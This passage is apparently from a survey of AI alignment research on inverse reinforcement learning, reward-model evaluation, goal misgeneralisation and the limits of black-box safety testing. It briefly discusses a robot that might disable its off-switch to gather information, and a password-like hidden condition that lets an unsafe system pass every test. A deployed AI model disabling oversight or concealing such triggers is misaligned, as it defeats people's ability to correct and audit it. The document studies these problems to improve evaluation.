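Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, object that the original paper finds the robot's best action only under "unrealistic normality and soft-max assumptions", meaning that the robot's belief follows a bell curve and the person's noisy choices follow a particular formula. This criticism fits the second theorem better than the first, which allows any belief but requires a rational person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that their game has a single round and that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about $U$. If the robot could learn about $U$ elsewhere, it might do better to disable the switch, gather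 that information and then decide for itself.

Russell's reply, in the lecture slides described earlier, is that theory can begin with an ideal case and approach real people by stages, as in the move from a rational person to a noisy one. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) took another step in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They used the fact that the person already knows $\theta$ to exponentially reduce the computation needed to solve assistance games, and the same change let them relax the assumption that she is rational.

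This is a reasonable research plan, and many sciences have worked that way. But it gives us a reason to trust a system built today only if a guarantee weakens gradually as the model of the human becomes less accurate. If a slightly wrong model can lead to completely wrong values, even a late stage of the plan gives us little reason for trust. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the effects of a wrong model to future work, and others have since studied them for inverse reinforcement learning in general.

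### Three standard models and the errors they tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examine the three human models that researchers use most. In the optimal model, the person takes only the best actions. In the Boltzmann model, the chance of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$P(a\mid s)\;\propto\; e^{Q^*(s,a)/T}$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total reward she would get by taking $a$ and making the best choices afterwards. This is noisy rationality again, extended from two options to many.

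In the third model, maximum causal entropy, the person acts as though she received her ordinary reward plus a bonus, with weight $\alpha$, for being unpredictable. She can therefore choose a worse action more often than a better one. Suppose one café serves a single dish worth 10 to her and another serves ten dishes worth 9 each. The first café is the better choice. With $\alpha=1$ and no discounting, the second gets a bonus of $\ln 10$, about 2.3, for the variety of choices it allows, so she goes there about 79% of the time.

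Skalse and Abate then suppose that the learner assumes one model while the person follows another. The learner has unlimited data and picks a reward function that would produce the observed behaviour if its own model were right. They ask which differences between the two models are harmless, by two standards. The weaker requires that the learned and true reward functions have the same optimal policies. The stronger requires that they rank all policies in the same order, which matters if a machine may not find an optimal policy. For each standard, they give necessary and sufficient conditions, which cover every possible error in the model.

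| Model the learner assumes | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None, and the ranking can be wrong even if the model is correct |
| Boltzmann | Any behaviour in which every action has some chance and the best actions are the most frequent | A wrong temperature only |
| Maximum causal entropy | A set with no simple description | A wrong weight $\alpha$ only |

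A wrong temperature is harmless because it scales every reward by the same factor. Take the earlier commuter, who chooses the train nine times in ten. A learner that assumes a temperature of 1 infers that the train is better by 2.2. If her temperature is really 2, the true difference is 4.4. The learner also estimates every other difference in her rewards at half its true size, so it still ranks her options correctly.

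This works only if she has one temperature. Suppose she is careful in the morning, with a temperature of 1, and tired in the evening, with a temperature of 3, but picks her better option nine times in ten at both times. The true difference in value between her options is 2.2 in the morning and 6.6 in the evening, but a learner that assumes a temperature of 1 throughout infers 2.2 for both. It still identifies her better option at each time. But if it can provide only one of the two, it cannot tell that the evening choice matters three times as much to her.

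It is encouraging that, under the weaker standard, the Boltzmann model tolerates many biases without anyone having to describe them in detail. But this works only if people choose the best action more often than any other. That isn't true of the woman who eats cake every evening against her own values, or of anyone else who usually gives in to a temptation.

### Measuring how far apart two reward functions are

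Requiring exactly the right optimal policies, or exactly the right ranking, is so strict that a learned reward function would fail for misjudging one trivial choice, even though people could use it safely. To study small errors, we need a measure of distance between reward functions, and ordinary geometric distance is unsuitable. Multiplying every reward by a thousand produces a reward function that is far from the original but has the same preferences. A reward function with very small values is close to its negative, although their preferences are opposite.

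Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, solve this by putting both reward functions into a standard form before comparing them. The name is short for Standardised Reward Comparison. First, they remove changes that cannot affect the ranking of policies. One of these is potential shaping, the kind of change in the earlier kitchen example. Another is moving reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same, for example by replacing an even chance of 0 or 10 with a certain 5. Next they rescale each reward function so that its length is 1, treating its values as the coordinates of a point. In the version that Skalse and Abate later used, the distance is then

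$$d(R_1,R_2)=\tfrac12\,\lVert s(R_1)-s(R_2)\rVert$$

where $s(R)$ is the standard form. It is 0 if the two rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. The standard forms of two unrelated reward functions are roughly at right angles, which puts them about 0.71 apart. A reward function that rates all policies equally is 0.5 away from any that does not.

Suppose, for example, that a machine repeatedly chooses among three replies, and its choice has no effect on later situations. The replies' true rewards are 1, 2 and 6. Standardising them then means subtracting the average, which gives $-2$, $-1$ and 3, and dividing by the length of the resulting vector. Learned rewards of 10, 20 and 60 have the same standard form, so their distance from the truth is 0. Learned rewards of 2, 1 and 6 put the two worse replies in the wrong order, and their distance is about 0.19.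 Learned rewards of 6, 2 and 1 are at a distance of about 0.94.

The main theorems connect this distance to regret. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total of true reward under policy $\pi$. For any two policies where the learned reward rates $\pi'$ at least as highly as $\pi$,

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi')\;\le\;K\,\big(\max J-\min J\big)\,d(R_{\text{true}},R_{\text{learned}})$$

for some constant $K$. The left side is what people lose when a machine moves from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ because the learned reward approves. A small distance is therefore sufficient for a low worst-case loss. There is also a matching lower bound. For some pair of policies the loss is at least a second positive constant times the same range and the same distance. If the distance is large, then, the learned reward approves at least one change that is seriously bad, so a small distance is necessary as well. Any other measure with both properties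 can differ from this one only by constant factors.

These bounds cover changes that stop short of the optimum. In the example with learned rewards of 2, 1 and 6, the third reply is best under both reward functions. A policy that gives the third reply 20% of the time and the second 80% of the time averages 2.0 by the learned reward and 2.8 by the true one. Switching to always giving the first reply keeps the learned average at 2.0, so the learned reward does not rule out the change, but the true average falls to 1.0, a loss of 1.8 out of a possible range of 5.

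The theorems don't guarantee that $K$ is small, and they assume a finite number of states and actions. Skalse and colleagues also tested how closely such distances track regret in practice, using 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.856 for one STARC metric, against 0.778 and 0.782 for two earlier measures, EPIC and DARD. In a continuous task with a simulated robot arm, sampling noise made the estimates much less accurate. The estimated distance between two reward functions was about 0.9 when the true distance was 0, in a version of the metric that runs from 0 to 2. The estimates still put the reward functions in the expected order.

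Calculating the distance requires both the learned reward function and the true one. Researchers know the true one in a simulation they built themselves, but not for a real person, so the distance is mainly useful in proofs and in experiments with a known answer. It also offers a limited check on real systems, because distances of this kind obey the triangle inequality. If two learned reward functions are 0.6 apart, at least one of them is 0.3 or more from the true one. If they are close together, both may be right or both may share the same mistake.

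### When small errors become large

Once we can measure the distance between two sets of values, we can ask whether a slightly wrong human model leads to slightly wrong values. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives another exact condition for the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models. The learned values are certain to be within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the true ones if and only if the real person behaves exactly as the assumed model predicts for somebody whose values are within $\varepsilon$ of hers. So a bias is tolerable if it makes her behave like an unbiased person with nearly the same values.

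Many plausible errors fail this test. One is an error in the discount rate $\gamma$. Researchers' estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, and Skalse and Abate prove that if the learner's $\gamma$ differs at all from the person's, no distance below 0.5 can be guaranteed. This holds in every environment where actions have any effect, and for every human model that is unaffected by potential shaping, including all three standard ones.

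Their explanation uses an environment with three states, which we can picture as a walk home. A woman can go straight home or go through a park first. Entering the park is worth 1 to her and everything else is worth 0, so under the Boltzmann model with a temperature of 1 she goes through the park about 73% of the time. Her discount rate is 0.9 per step, but the learner assumes it is 0.95.

The true reward function fits her behaviour, but so does one that gives $-94$ for entering the park and $+100$ for the step from the park to home. With a discount rate of 0.95, this second function values the park route at $-94+95=1$, so it also predicts that she goes through the park 73% of the time. Observing more of her walks would not distinguish the two functions. But at her real discount rate of 0.9, the second function values the park route at $-94+90=-4$. A machine that has learned this function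 and plans with a rate of 0.9, perhaps because somebody has since corrected its rate, will steer her away from the park she likes.

A smaller error in the discount rate doesn't remove the problem, but the misleading rewards must be larger. If the learner assumes a rate of 0.9001, the reward for leaving the park must exceed 10,000 before the preference reverses. Most people would immediately reject such a reward function. Skalse and Abate accept that their analysis covers the worst case, and that limiting which reward functions the learner may consider could remove these examples. But the limits would have to allow the true reward function, and observed behaviour can't confirm that they do.

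They prove the same result for errors about how the world responds to actions. In one example, a person moves around a grid where the floor may be slippery. If it is, a step to the right goes right, up-right or down-right with equal chance. One reward function gives $-1$ for moving straight right and $+2$ for either diagonal to the right, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. On a slippery floor, a step right is worth $(-1+2+2)/3=1$ on average, so this function looks the same as a simple preference for going right. On a dry floor, every step goes straight, so the same function favours going left. A learner that wrongly believes the floor is slippery may therefore watch someone walk right and learn a reward function that favours walking left.

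Another theorem concerns small errors in the observed policy, which always occur when researchers estimate behaviour from a sample. For any human model in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward, an arbitrarily small change in the policy can correspond to a very large distance between reward functions. For example, suppose a person chooses tea over coffee 50.1% of the time. After 10,000 observations the typical sampling error is about half a percentage point, so the learner may easily conclude that she prefers coffee. The inferred reward function is then as far from her true one as it can be. But this result seems less worrying than the one about discounting, because STARC distances ignore the overall size of rewards, and a person who is almost indifferent loses very little by getting the wrong drink.

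An earlier, more hopeful analysis by Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, identified conditions under which the error in the learned reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model. Skalse and Abate reply that many of those results depend on a condition called strong log-concavity, and that nobody has shown that it normally holds. They also object that the analysis assumes a single best-fitting reward function and uses the ordinary geometric distance. The disagreement is partly about which cases matter. A developer who wants to rely on the 2022 results has to show that their conditions hold for the people and the task in question.

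### Describing or learning people's biases

One response to wrong models of people is to build better ones. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, added false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting to the model, so that a learner could attribute a choice to ignorance or temptation. They then gave human volunteers the same observations and asked what the person in the example preferred. The volunteers, much like the model, explained choices by systematic mistakes. This is useful support, but it consists of agreement with human judgement, so the evidence for a premise of the formal approach came from the empirical one.

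Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference*, simulated people with various biases by changing the equation that defines optimal choice. When the learner treated a biased person's systematic errors as random, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored her behaviour and kept its prior. When it had the right model of her bias, it could learn more from her than from a perfectly rational person.

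Writing every bias down by hand is slow, and psychologists don't agree on a complete list. Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, tried instead to learn from data how a person plans. They trained a neural network to imitate the planning of simulated people with known biases. As expected from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems, this needed an extra assumption. The researchers had to either know the true reward in some tasks or assume that the person was close to optimal.

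Shah and colleagues found that using a learned planner could give more accurate values than assuming the wrong bias. But replacing an exact planning algorithm with a trainable approximation lost more accuracy than learning the bias gained. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, machines would need a middle course between pure learning from data and built-in knowledge of human biases. Better networks may since have reduced the loss from approximation, but the method would still need tasks with known rewards. For a real person, somebody has to decide what those rewards are, most likely by asking her or by judging on her behalf.

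## How agreement with human judgement is measured, and what a score certifies

Even methods that aim at proof rely on people's judgements for some of their premises, so it matters how well researchers can measure agreement with those judgements. They usually use a held-out test.

### From pairs of replies to a percentage

The test measures held-out agreement, the share of unseen comparisons in which the reward model gives the higher score to the reply that a person preferred. When both replies get the same score, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, count the tie as half a success. A reward model that agrees with the person on 740 of 1,000 pairs, disagrees on 240 and ties on 20 therefore scores 75%. One that gives every reply the same score gets 50%, the same as guessing.

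This figure is imprecise because it depends partly on which pairs happen to be in the test. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports 95% confidence intervals of about three percentage points either way for tests of roughly 1,000 pairs. A one-point lead on a test of that size is therefore weak evidence that one reward model is better than another.

The score also depends on which judgements the researchers keep. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) dropped 151 of 972 judgements because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other odd behaviour by the raters. *DualEval* (2026) tested reward models only on pairs with a clear human winner. Both choices are sensible, but they mean that the first paper's scores describe agreement with attentive raters, and the second's describe agreement on pairs where people had a clear preference. The *DualEval* results also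 vary a lot by subject. The better of two reward models predicted the winner in 87.5% of 120 mathematics pairs but only 73.9% of 195 coding pairs, and the other did so in 70.8% and 57.3%.

### The limit set by people's disagreement

A reward model cannot agree with everyone if people disagree with each other. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts independently compared the research reports in each of 5,651 pairs. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Agreement was higher on law and science than on the arts and daily life. A model trained on these labels matched the labels on 65.68% of held-out pairs. The paper treats 71.4% as a "practical upper bound" and concludes that most of the remaining error comes from ambiguous pairs.

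The true limit may be higher, because a model can learn to predict the majority. Suppose a share $q$ of people prefer the more popular of two replies. Two people picked at random agree with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$, but a model that always picks the more popular reply agrees with a random person with probability $q$. If $q$ is 0.8 for every pair, two people agree 68% of the time and the model agrees with a person 80% of the time.

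An agreement rate of 71.4% is therefore compatible with a limit from 71.4% to about 83%. The limit is 71.4% if people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on all the others, and about 83% if they split in the same proportion on every pair. The model's 65.68% covers about three quarters of the distance from guessing to the lower limit but only about half the distance to the higher one, so the model could still have a good deal to learn.

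People don't always agree with themselves either. Ten participants in the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* study judged the same pairs of replies again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same reply in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one reply much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, the true overall rate could easily be ten points higher or lower, but the result suggests that some of the disagreement between people comes from each person's own inconsistency.

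Some of the disagreement reflects real differences in what people want, but a test against the majority's choice counts all of it as error. Ma and colleagues built a test in which both replies were of good general quality but only one met a particular user's needs. Without the user's history, the best reward model, Gemini-3-Flash, got between 72% and 76% right, depending on the subject. Adding the raw history made the models less accurate on average, while first turning it into a list of likely needs restored their accuracy and often improved it.

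A reward model can score higher without having learned values any better. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten models on human choices between assistant replies. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1, no model that used the text alone reached 0.74. When they added the reply's length, its toxicity, its similarity to the prompt and whether it was a refusal, the best model reached 0.84. These features clearly help predict what raters choose, but if raters favour long replies by mistake, a reward model that makes the same mistake will agree with them more often.

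### RewardBench 2

Developers compare reward models on public benchmarks, of which RewardBench is the most widely used. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor, on which models score about 20 points lower on average. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions that people had put to chatbots, and the researchers checked that none overlapped with twenty common tests of language models.

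In five of the six domains, each prompt comes with one right reply and three wrong ones. The reward model succeeds only if it scores the right reply highest, so random guessing succeeds on 25% of prompts. This is harder than judging a pair, because a model that scores the right reply above each wrong one 90% of the time, independently of the others, succeeds on only 73% of prompts.

The remaining domain, Ties, uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without scoring one right answer much higher than another. If it gives "red" 5 points, "green" 3 and the wrong answer "brown" 2, the order is correct, but the model loses marks because the gap between the two right answers is larger than the gap between "green" and "brown".

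The table gives the results of the top model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B.

| Domain | Prompts | Basis for the right answer | Top model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models agree on which replies are accurate | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checks the instruction, for example to avoid the letter "u" | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | Majority vote over answers, then a manual check | 77.6 |
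| Safety | 450 | Written rules for when to refuse, then a manual check | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | The wrong replies answer a slightly altered prompt | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | Manual check | 81.2 |

The overall score of 84.1 is a plain average of the six domains, so the 160 prompts with precise instructions count as much as the 495 on focus. Weighting every prompt equally would give about 89. Both averages are valid, but the score of 66.3 on precise instructions matters more to a developer whose users often give them.

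Few of these right answers record what people preferred. Malik and colleagues chose clear-cut correctness because preferences are subjective, and in the safety domain they tried to avoid cases where users might disagree about what a model should do. This explains how a reward model can score 84% when experts comparing research reports agree with each other only 71% of the time. It also means we can learn little about contested cases from a high score. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, for example, scores 76.5 on RewardBench 2. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compares the same model's scores with human ratings on 500 items and finds a rank correlation of only 0.246. On the 65% of items where people disagreed most, the correlation falls to 0.108.

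Language models also decided many of the factual answers. Malik and colleagues spot-checked these answers, but the benchmark may still reward agreement with a mistake if both judges made it.

### Whether the score predicts the policy

Developers want a reward model mainly to improve a policy, so a useful test should predict how good that policy will be. Malik and colleagues examined this for two uses of reward models. One was best-of-$N$ sampling, in which a fixed policy writes $N$ replies and the reward model picks one. A language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, wrote 16 replies to each question from seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and similar skills, and each of 113 reward models chose among them. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its choices was 0.87, so the benchmark accounts for about three quarters of the variation in quality. Most of the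 seven tests have right answers, so the result is stronger evidence about picking correct replies than about picking replies that people like.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, benchmark scores could be used to identify poor reward models but not to rank the decent ones. Malik and colleagues used PPO, a standard algorithm, to train the same language model with each of 17 reward models. Before training, the language model averaged 54.1 over nine tests. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality, close to the 60.3 of a comparable model trained directly on preferences.

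It also did not capture the effect of lineage, meaning the model from which a reward model was built. Reward models built from Llama 3.1 Instruct were among the best on the benchmark, but they often failed to improve the Tulu policy, although both come from the same original Llama model. Results also fell sharply if the reward model's training prompts differed from those used for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to a model from their own policy's family, rather than simply download the reward model. They reported each policy at its best point during training, so their figures would not show a later decline from overoptimisation, where further gains in the learned reward make the policy worse.

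Ma and colleagues claim more for their test of personal preferences, calling it a faithful predictor of how a reward model will steer a policy. Their figures support this only weakly. Across six reward models, the rank correlation between test accuracy and policy quality was 0.26 for best-of-$N$ and 0.37 for PPO. That is better than the older tests they compared it with, but with only six models, chance alone often produces correlations this large. The narrow confidence intervals they cite are for each model's accuracy and don't make up for having so few models.

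Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, used reinforcement learning to train four small language models with 13 reward models each. They measured true reward with a gold reward model, a separate reward model that stands in for human judgement in an experiment. The correlation between ranking accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even when they measured accuracy on examples from the policy's own training prompts. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was "markedly less predictive". These results are compatible with the 0.87 of Malik and colleagues, which was for choosing among finished replies. Both groups found that benchmark scores are weak predictors of the result of reinforcement learning.

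Part of the reason is that some mistakes by a reward model help. In the simplified setting that Shang and colleagues analyse, training raises or lowers the policy's preference for reply $y$ at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(\hat r(y)-\bar r\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the reply's current probability and $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. Suppose the policy gives an excellent reply one time in a thousand, a mediocre one 20% of the time and bad ones otherwise, and that the true rewards are 1, 0.8 and $-1$. The average is about $-0.64$. The excellent reply's rate is then $0.001\times1.64$, or 0.0016, and the mediocre reply's is $0.2\times1.44$, or 0.29. Training strengthens the mediocre reply about 175 times as fast, and the policy can get stuck on it for a very long time.

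If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre reply at $-1$, only the excellent reply gains. A held-out test that compares mediocre with bad replies would count this helpful error as a failure. Shang and colleagues therefore propose a version of accuracy that ignores a wrong ranking if all the worse replies still score below the policy's average. This version usually predicts the outcome better than ordinary accuracy does, but still doesn't predict it well.

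Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own replies. They prove that the time needed to raise true reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$\big(\text{average variance of the scores}\big)^{-1/3}$$

Suppose a policy gives two replies equally often, and the reward model scores them 0.51 and 0.50. The variance of these scores is 0.000025. If another policy's two equally likely replies score 0.51 and $-1$, the variance is about 0.57. Other things being equal, the minimum training time is about 28 times longer for the first policy, even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly for both. The best reward model therefore depends on the policy being trained.

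Razin and colleagues also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can improve a policy arbitrarily more slowly than one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. A reward model that puts the best of 1,000 possible replies first and the other 999 in reverse order gets only 0.2% of the pairs right, but a policy trained to maximize its scores can still learn to give the best reply.

These results concern how well a reward model trains a policy, not whether people can trust it. A reward model with almost no variance may leave the policy nearly unchanged, which wastes effort but is unlikely to do much harm. Razin and colleagues still regard low accuracy as a sign that a policy may raise the learned reward without raising the true one. A developer has good reason to reject a reward model that scores badly on relevant comparisons, but a high score is much weaker evidence that the resulting policy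 will be good.

### What a clean record permits

Suppose now that researchers test the finished policy directly, and it passes every time. If it fails on an unknown share $p$ of cases, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 is the negative of the natural logarithm of 0.05, rounded. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 0.0003, which allows about 300,000 failures in a billion uses. The researchers would need three billion tests without a failure to lower the bound to one failure in a billion uses. The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, a run of tests with no failures would occur less than one time in twenty.

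Real scores usually include some failures. The top model's score of 98.4 on the Focus domain means eight mistakes in 495 prompts, an observed error rate of 1.6%. The same kind of calculation gives an upper bound of about 2.9% on the error rate.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent draws from the same mix of cases that users will bring, so a thousand rewordings of one question do not count as a thousand tests. Reusing a test causes a similar problem, because developers keep the changes that raised the score, and some of those changes help only on that test. Malik and colleagues saw a possible sign of this in the original RewardBench. Scores on the old and new versions matched less closely for other developers' reward models than for the team's own models, which it had not tuned to either benchmark.

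Graders also have to recognise failures. If they notice only half of them, the bound doubles to $6/n$. The bound limits how often failures happen but not how bad they are. Regret depends on both, so 300,000 slightly clumsy replies may matter less than one piece of disastrous advice.

### A short test that proves alignment

Under strong assumptions, a few questions can establish that a robot is aligned, which no number of spot checks could do. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) wanted a test, much like a driving test, that a person could give to any robot. They call a robot aligned to within $\epsilon$ if its regret is at most $\epsilon$ from every starting state, and exactly aligned if $\epsilon$ is zero.

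Their main theorem assumes that the person's reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the robot has its own weights $w'$ on the same features. The robot must also be rational, which here means that it takes an action only if no other action would bring more total reward by its own weights. Its weights then determine which actions it might take in every situation, including situations that nobody has tested. For each state, the tester compares an action $a$ that is best for the person with an action $b$ that is not, and checks that

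$$w'\cdot\big(\Phi_a-\Phi_b\big)>0$$

where $\Phi_a$ is the discounted total of each feature if the robot takes $a$ and then follows the person's best policy, and $\Phi_b$ is the same for $b$. If the robot's weights satisfy all of these inequalities, every policy that is optimal for the robot is also optimal for the person.

Most of the inequalities usually follow from a few others, so the test can be short. In one example, a robot moves around an island, and the person's reward is 50 for reaching the goal, −1 for each step on land and −50 for each step in the water. Two questions are enough to verify any rational robot. One tests whether it prefers reaching the goal to walking over more land, and the other whether it prefers land to water.

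The tester can obtain the evidence by reading the robot's weights, by asking for its reward or expected future reward in enough states, or by asking which of two courses of action it prefers. But Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of observations can verify exact alignment if the tester can only sample actions from a robot whose policy is unknown. For example, a robot that picks a bad action one time in a thousand has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 checks.

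Another theorem says that two tests can show that a rational robot is aligned to within $\epsilon$ in every one of an infinite family of environments that share the same states and human reward function. But the tester must be able to design both test environments and see the robot's complete policy in each.

Current language models do not meet these conditions. A language model gives some probability to every possible reply, so it is not rational in this sense unless its reward function scores all replies equally. Developers could make it always choose the most probable next word, but the resulting reply might not be the best one under any reward function the tester has asked about. The KL penalty in training is also designed to keep the policy from maximising the learned reward.

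It is also hard to determine what reward the policy has learned. Developers can read the reward model's weights, but the reward model is what the policy was trained to maximise, and the policy may have learned something else. They can prompt the policy to choose between two outcomes, but its choice is just another output, and nothing ensures that the same preference governs its behaviour elsewhere.

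There is a partial way round this. If training had reached the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective, the reward of each reply would be

$$\beta\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}$$

plus a constant for each prompt, and developers can calculate this from the two models. But real training may stop short of that optimum. Razin, Lin and colleagues also found that rewards of this kind depend heavily on surface wording. Raising the reward of one reply during training may do nothing for another reply with the same meaning, or may even lower its reward.

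The condition about shared features can partly be met. Many reward models end with a weighted sum of learned features, and Brown and colleagues point out that these features can be arbitrarily complex. But the person must value outcomes by the same features, and the tester must know the person's weights. When people can only say which outcomes they prefer, the test must estimate the weights, which makes it approximate. Brown and colleagues tried such approximate tests in a driving simulation. With a simulated person, the best tests were 100% accurate, and one of them needed only six questions. In a pilot study with real people's preferences, the test was 72% accurate.

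## What happens to each kind of assurance when situations change

Brown and colleagues assume that a robot acts on the same weights everywhere, which is why their short tests can cover untried situations. Developers can rarely rely on that assumption, and situations keep changing after testing ends. Users bring new tasks, a product reaches people unlike the original raters, a robot moves to another building, and developers update the model. These changes come from outside the system and would matter even if it never searched for high scores.

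When situations change, learned values may agree less with human judgement, and anyone who measures the agreement again can see this. A theorem about those values stays true, but the new situation may no longer meet its assumptions.

### Agreement on harder tasks

In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) tested three reward models on videos of real robots attempting everyday tasks. People had scored each attempt from 0 to 100, and the researchers measured how often each model ranked a pair of attempts in the same order as the human scores. One model had learned from successful demonstrations and artificially spoiled copies of them. Another was GPT-5, which they asked to reason about each video before scoring it. The third was a model for images and text that its developers had trained further to estimate a robot's progress.

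The models agreed with people on 72% to 77% of pairs when the robot picked up and placed objects. Agreement was in the low or mid 60s when the robot poured something or turned an object round. It was between 52% and 62%, not far above guessing, when the robot used a tool, for example to wipe a whiteboard.

These figures compare different tasks within one test, not the same task before and after a change. But they show what would happen if a developer tested a reward model on pick-and-place and then used it for tools. *DualEval* found a similar gap between mathematics and coding for language models.

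A score can also fall when every task is familiar but the mix changes. Suppose a reward model agrees with people on 75% of pick-and-place pairs and 57% of tool-use pairs. If four in five test pairs are pick-and-place, its overall score is 71%. In a workshop where four in five jobs need a tool, it would be 61%. Developers who know the new mix can calculate the new score in advance from the separate scores, but not if the mix includes a kind of task that the test left out.

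The robot reward models also tended to err in the same direction, by giving bad work high scores. In one video, a robot has to lift a lid with two hands and put it down without hitting a bowl. The lid hits the bowl, but all three models give high scores. In another, nuts spill beside a plate while two of the models' scores keep rising. Tian and colleagues blame training data that consists mostly of successes, in which getting closer to the goal and doing the job well nearly always go together.

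The researchers then gave GPT-5 examples of failure before it scored new attempts. Written descriptions made little difference. Adding videos improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding moment-by-moment scores for failed attempts improved it by about 10%, even on pouring and tool use. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, and human preferences were used to select the moment-by-moment scores, so the experiment shows that judgements about a new task help a reward model with that task. It is much weaker evidence that the model would cope with a task that nobody has judged.

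### Learning the wrong goal from a correct reward

A policy can learn the wrong goal even if its reward was correct in every training case. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known demonstration, using an agent trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The levels were randomly generated, but during training the coin was always at the right-hand end.

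The researchers then moved the coin. The agent could still get past the obstacles, but it generally ran to the end of the level and often ignored the coin on the way. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for a goal its trainers didn't intend.

The reward in CoinRun was correct, since the agent earned it only for reaching the coin. But the coin was always at the right-hand end of the training levels, so an agent pursuing the coin and an agent heading for that end would have earned the same reward. Adding more levels of this kind would not have distinguished them. The agent went to the end instead of the coin less often when the researchers put the coin in random places in some training levels.

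Checking the reward would therefore not have revealed the problem. Tests of the policy itself are most informative when they separate things that always occurred together in training.

### Conditions that are rare in testing

Langosco and colleagues knew which feature to vary, but developers often don't, and the condition that matters may almost never occur in their tests. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how much developers can learn from black-box tests, in which they see only a system's inputs and outputs.

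Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of test cases in which the condition occurs and $\delta$ its share in real use. Let $L$ be the difference that the condition makes to the average loss, on a scale from 0 to 1. The tester draws $m$ independent test cases and uses the results to estimate the average loss in real use. Srivastava compares a safe system with an unsafe one that behaves identically except under the condition. Whatever method the tester uses, the expected error for at least one of these systems is at least

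$$\frac{\delta L}{4}\,(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

Suppose an assistant responds well to most people but badly to people in distress. Its average loss is 0.1 with most users and 0.9 with distressed ones, so $L$ is 0.8. Distressed users appear in one in 10,000 test conversations, but they make up half the users at a crisis line that adopts the assistant. Its average loss there is 0.5. A safe assistant would have a loss of 0.1 with everyone.

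After 1,000 test conversations, there is a 90% chance that no distressed user has appeared. If none has, the tester has the same evidence about both assistants, and the safest estimate is 0.3, which is wrong by 0.2 whichever assistant is being tested. The formula gives a lower limit on the error of about 0.09, which is cautious because it is well below 0.2.

If the condition occurs in one test case in a thousand, the tester needs 1,000 cases on average to see it once, 2,996 for a 95% chance of seeing it, and 4,606 for a 99% chance. The 95% figure is the 3/n bound in another form.

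The result assumes the tester has no access to real use. A developer who knew a crisis line was going to adopt the assistant would test it on conversations with distressed people. The theorem is more worrying when nobody knows what the condition is.

It also assumes that the tester draws cases at random. For testers who choose each question in the light of earlier answers, Srivastava proves a lower limit of

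$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}\,(1-m\varepsilon)$$

With the numbers from the example, this limit is only about 0.00002, because the condition in this proof is, on average, as rare in real use as it is in testing. Srivastava then uses cryptography to create a condition that works like a password, which is present in every real use but which even these testers could not guess in a realistic amount of time.

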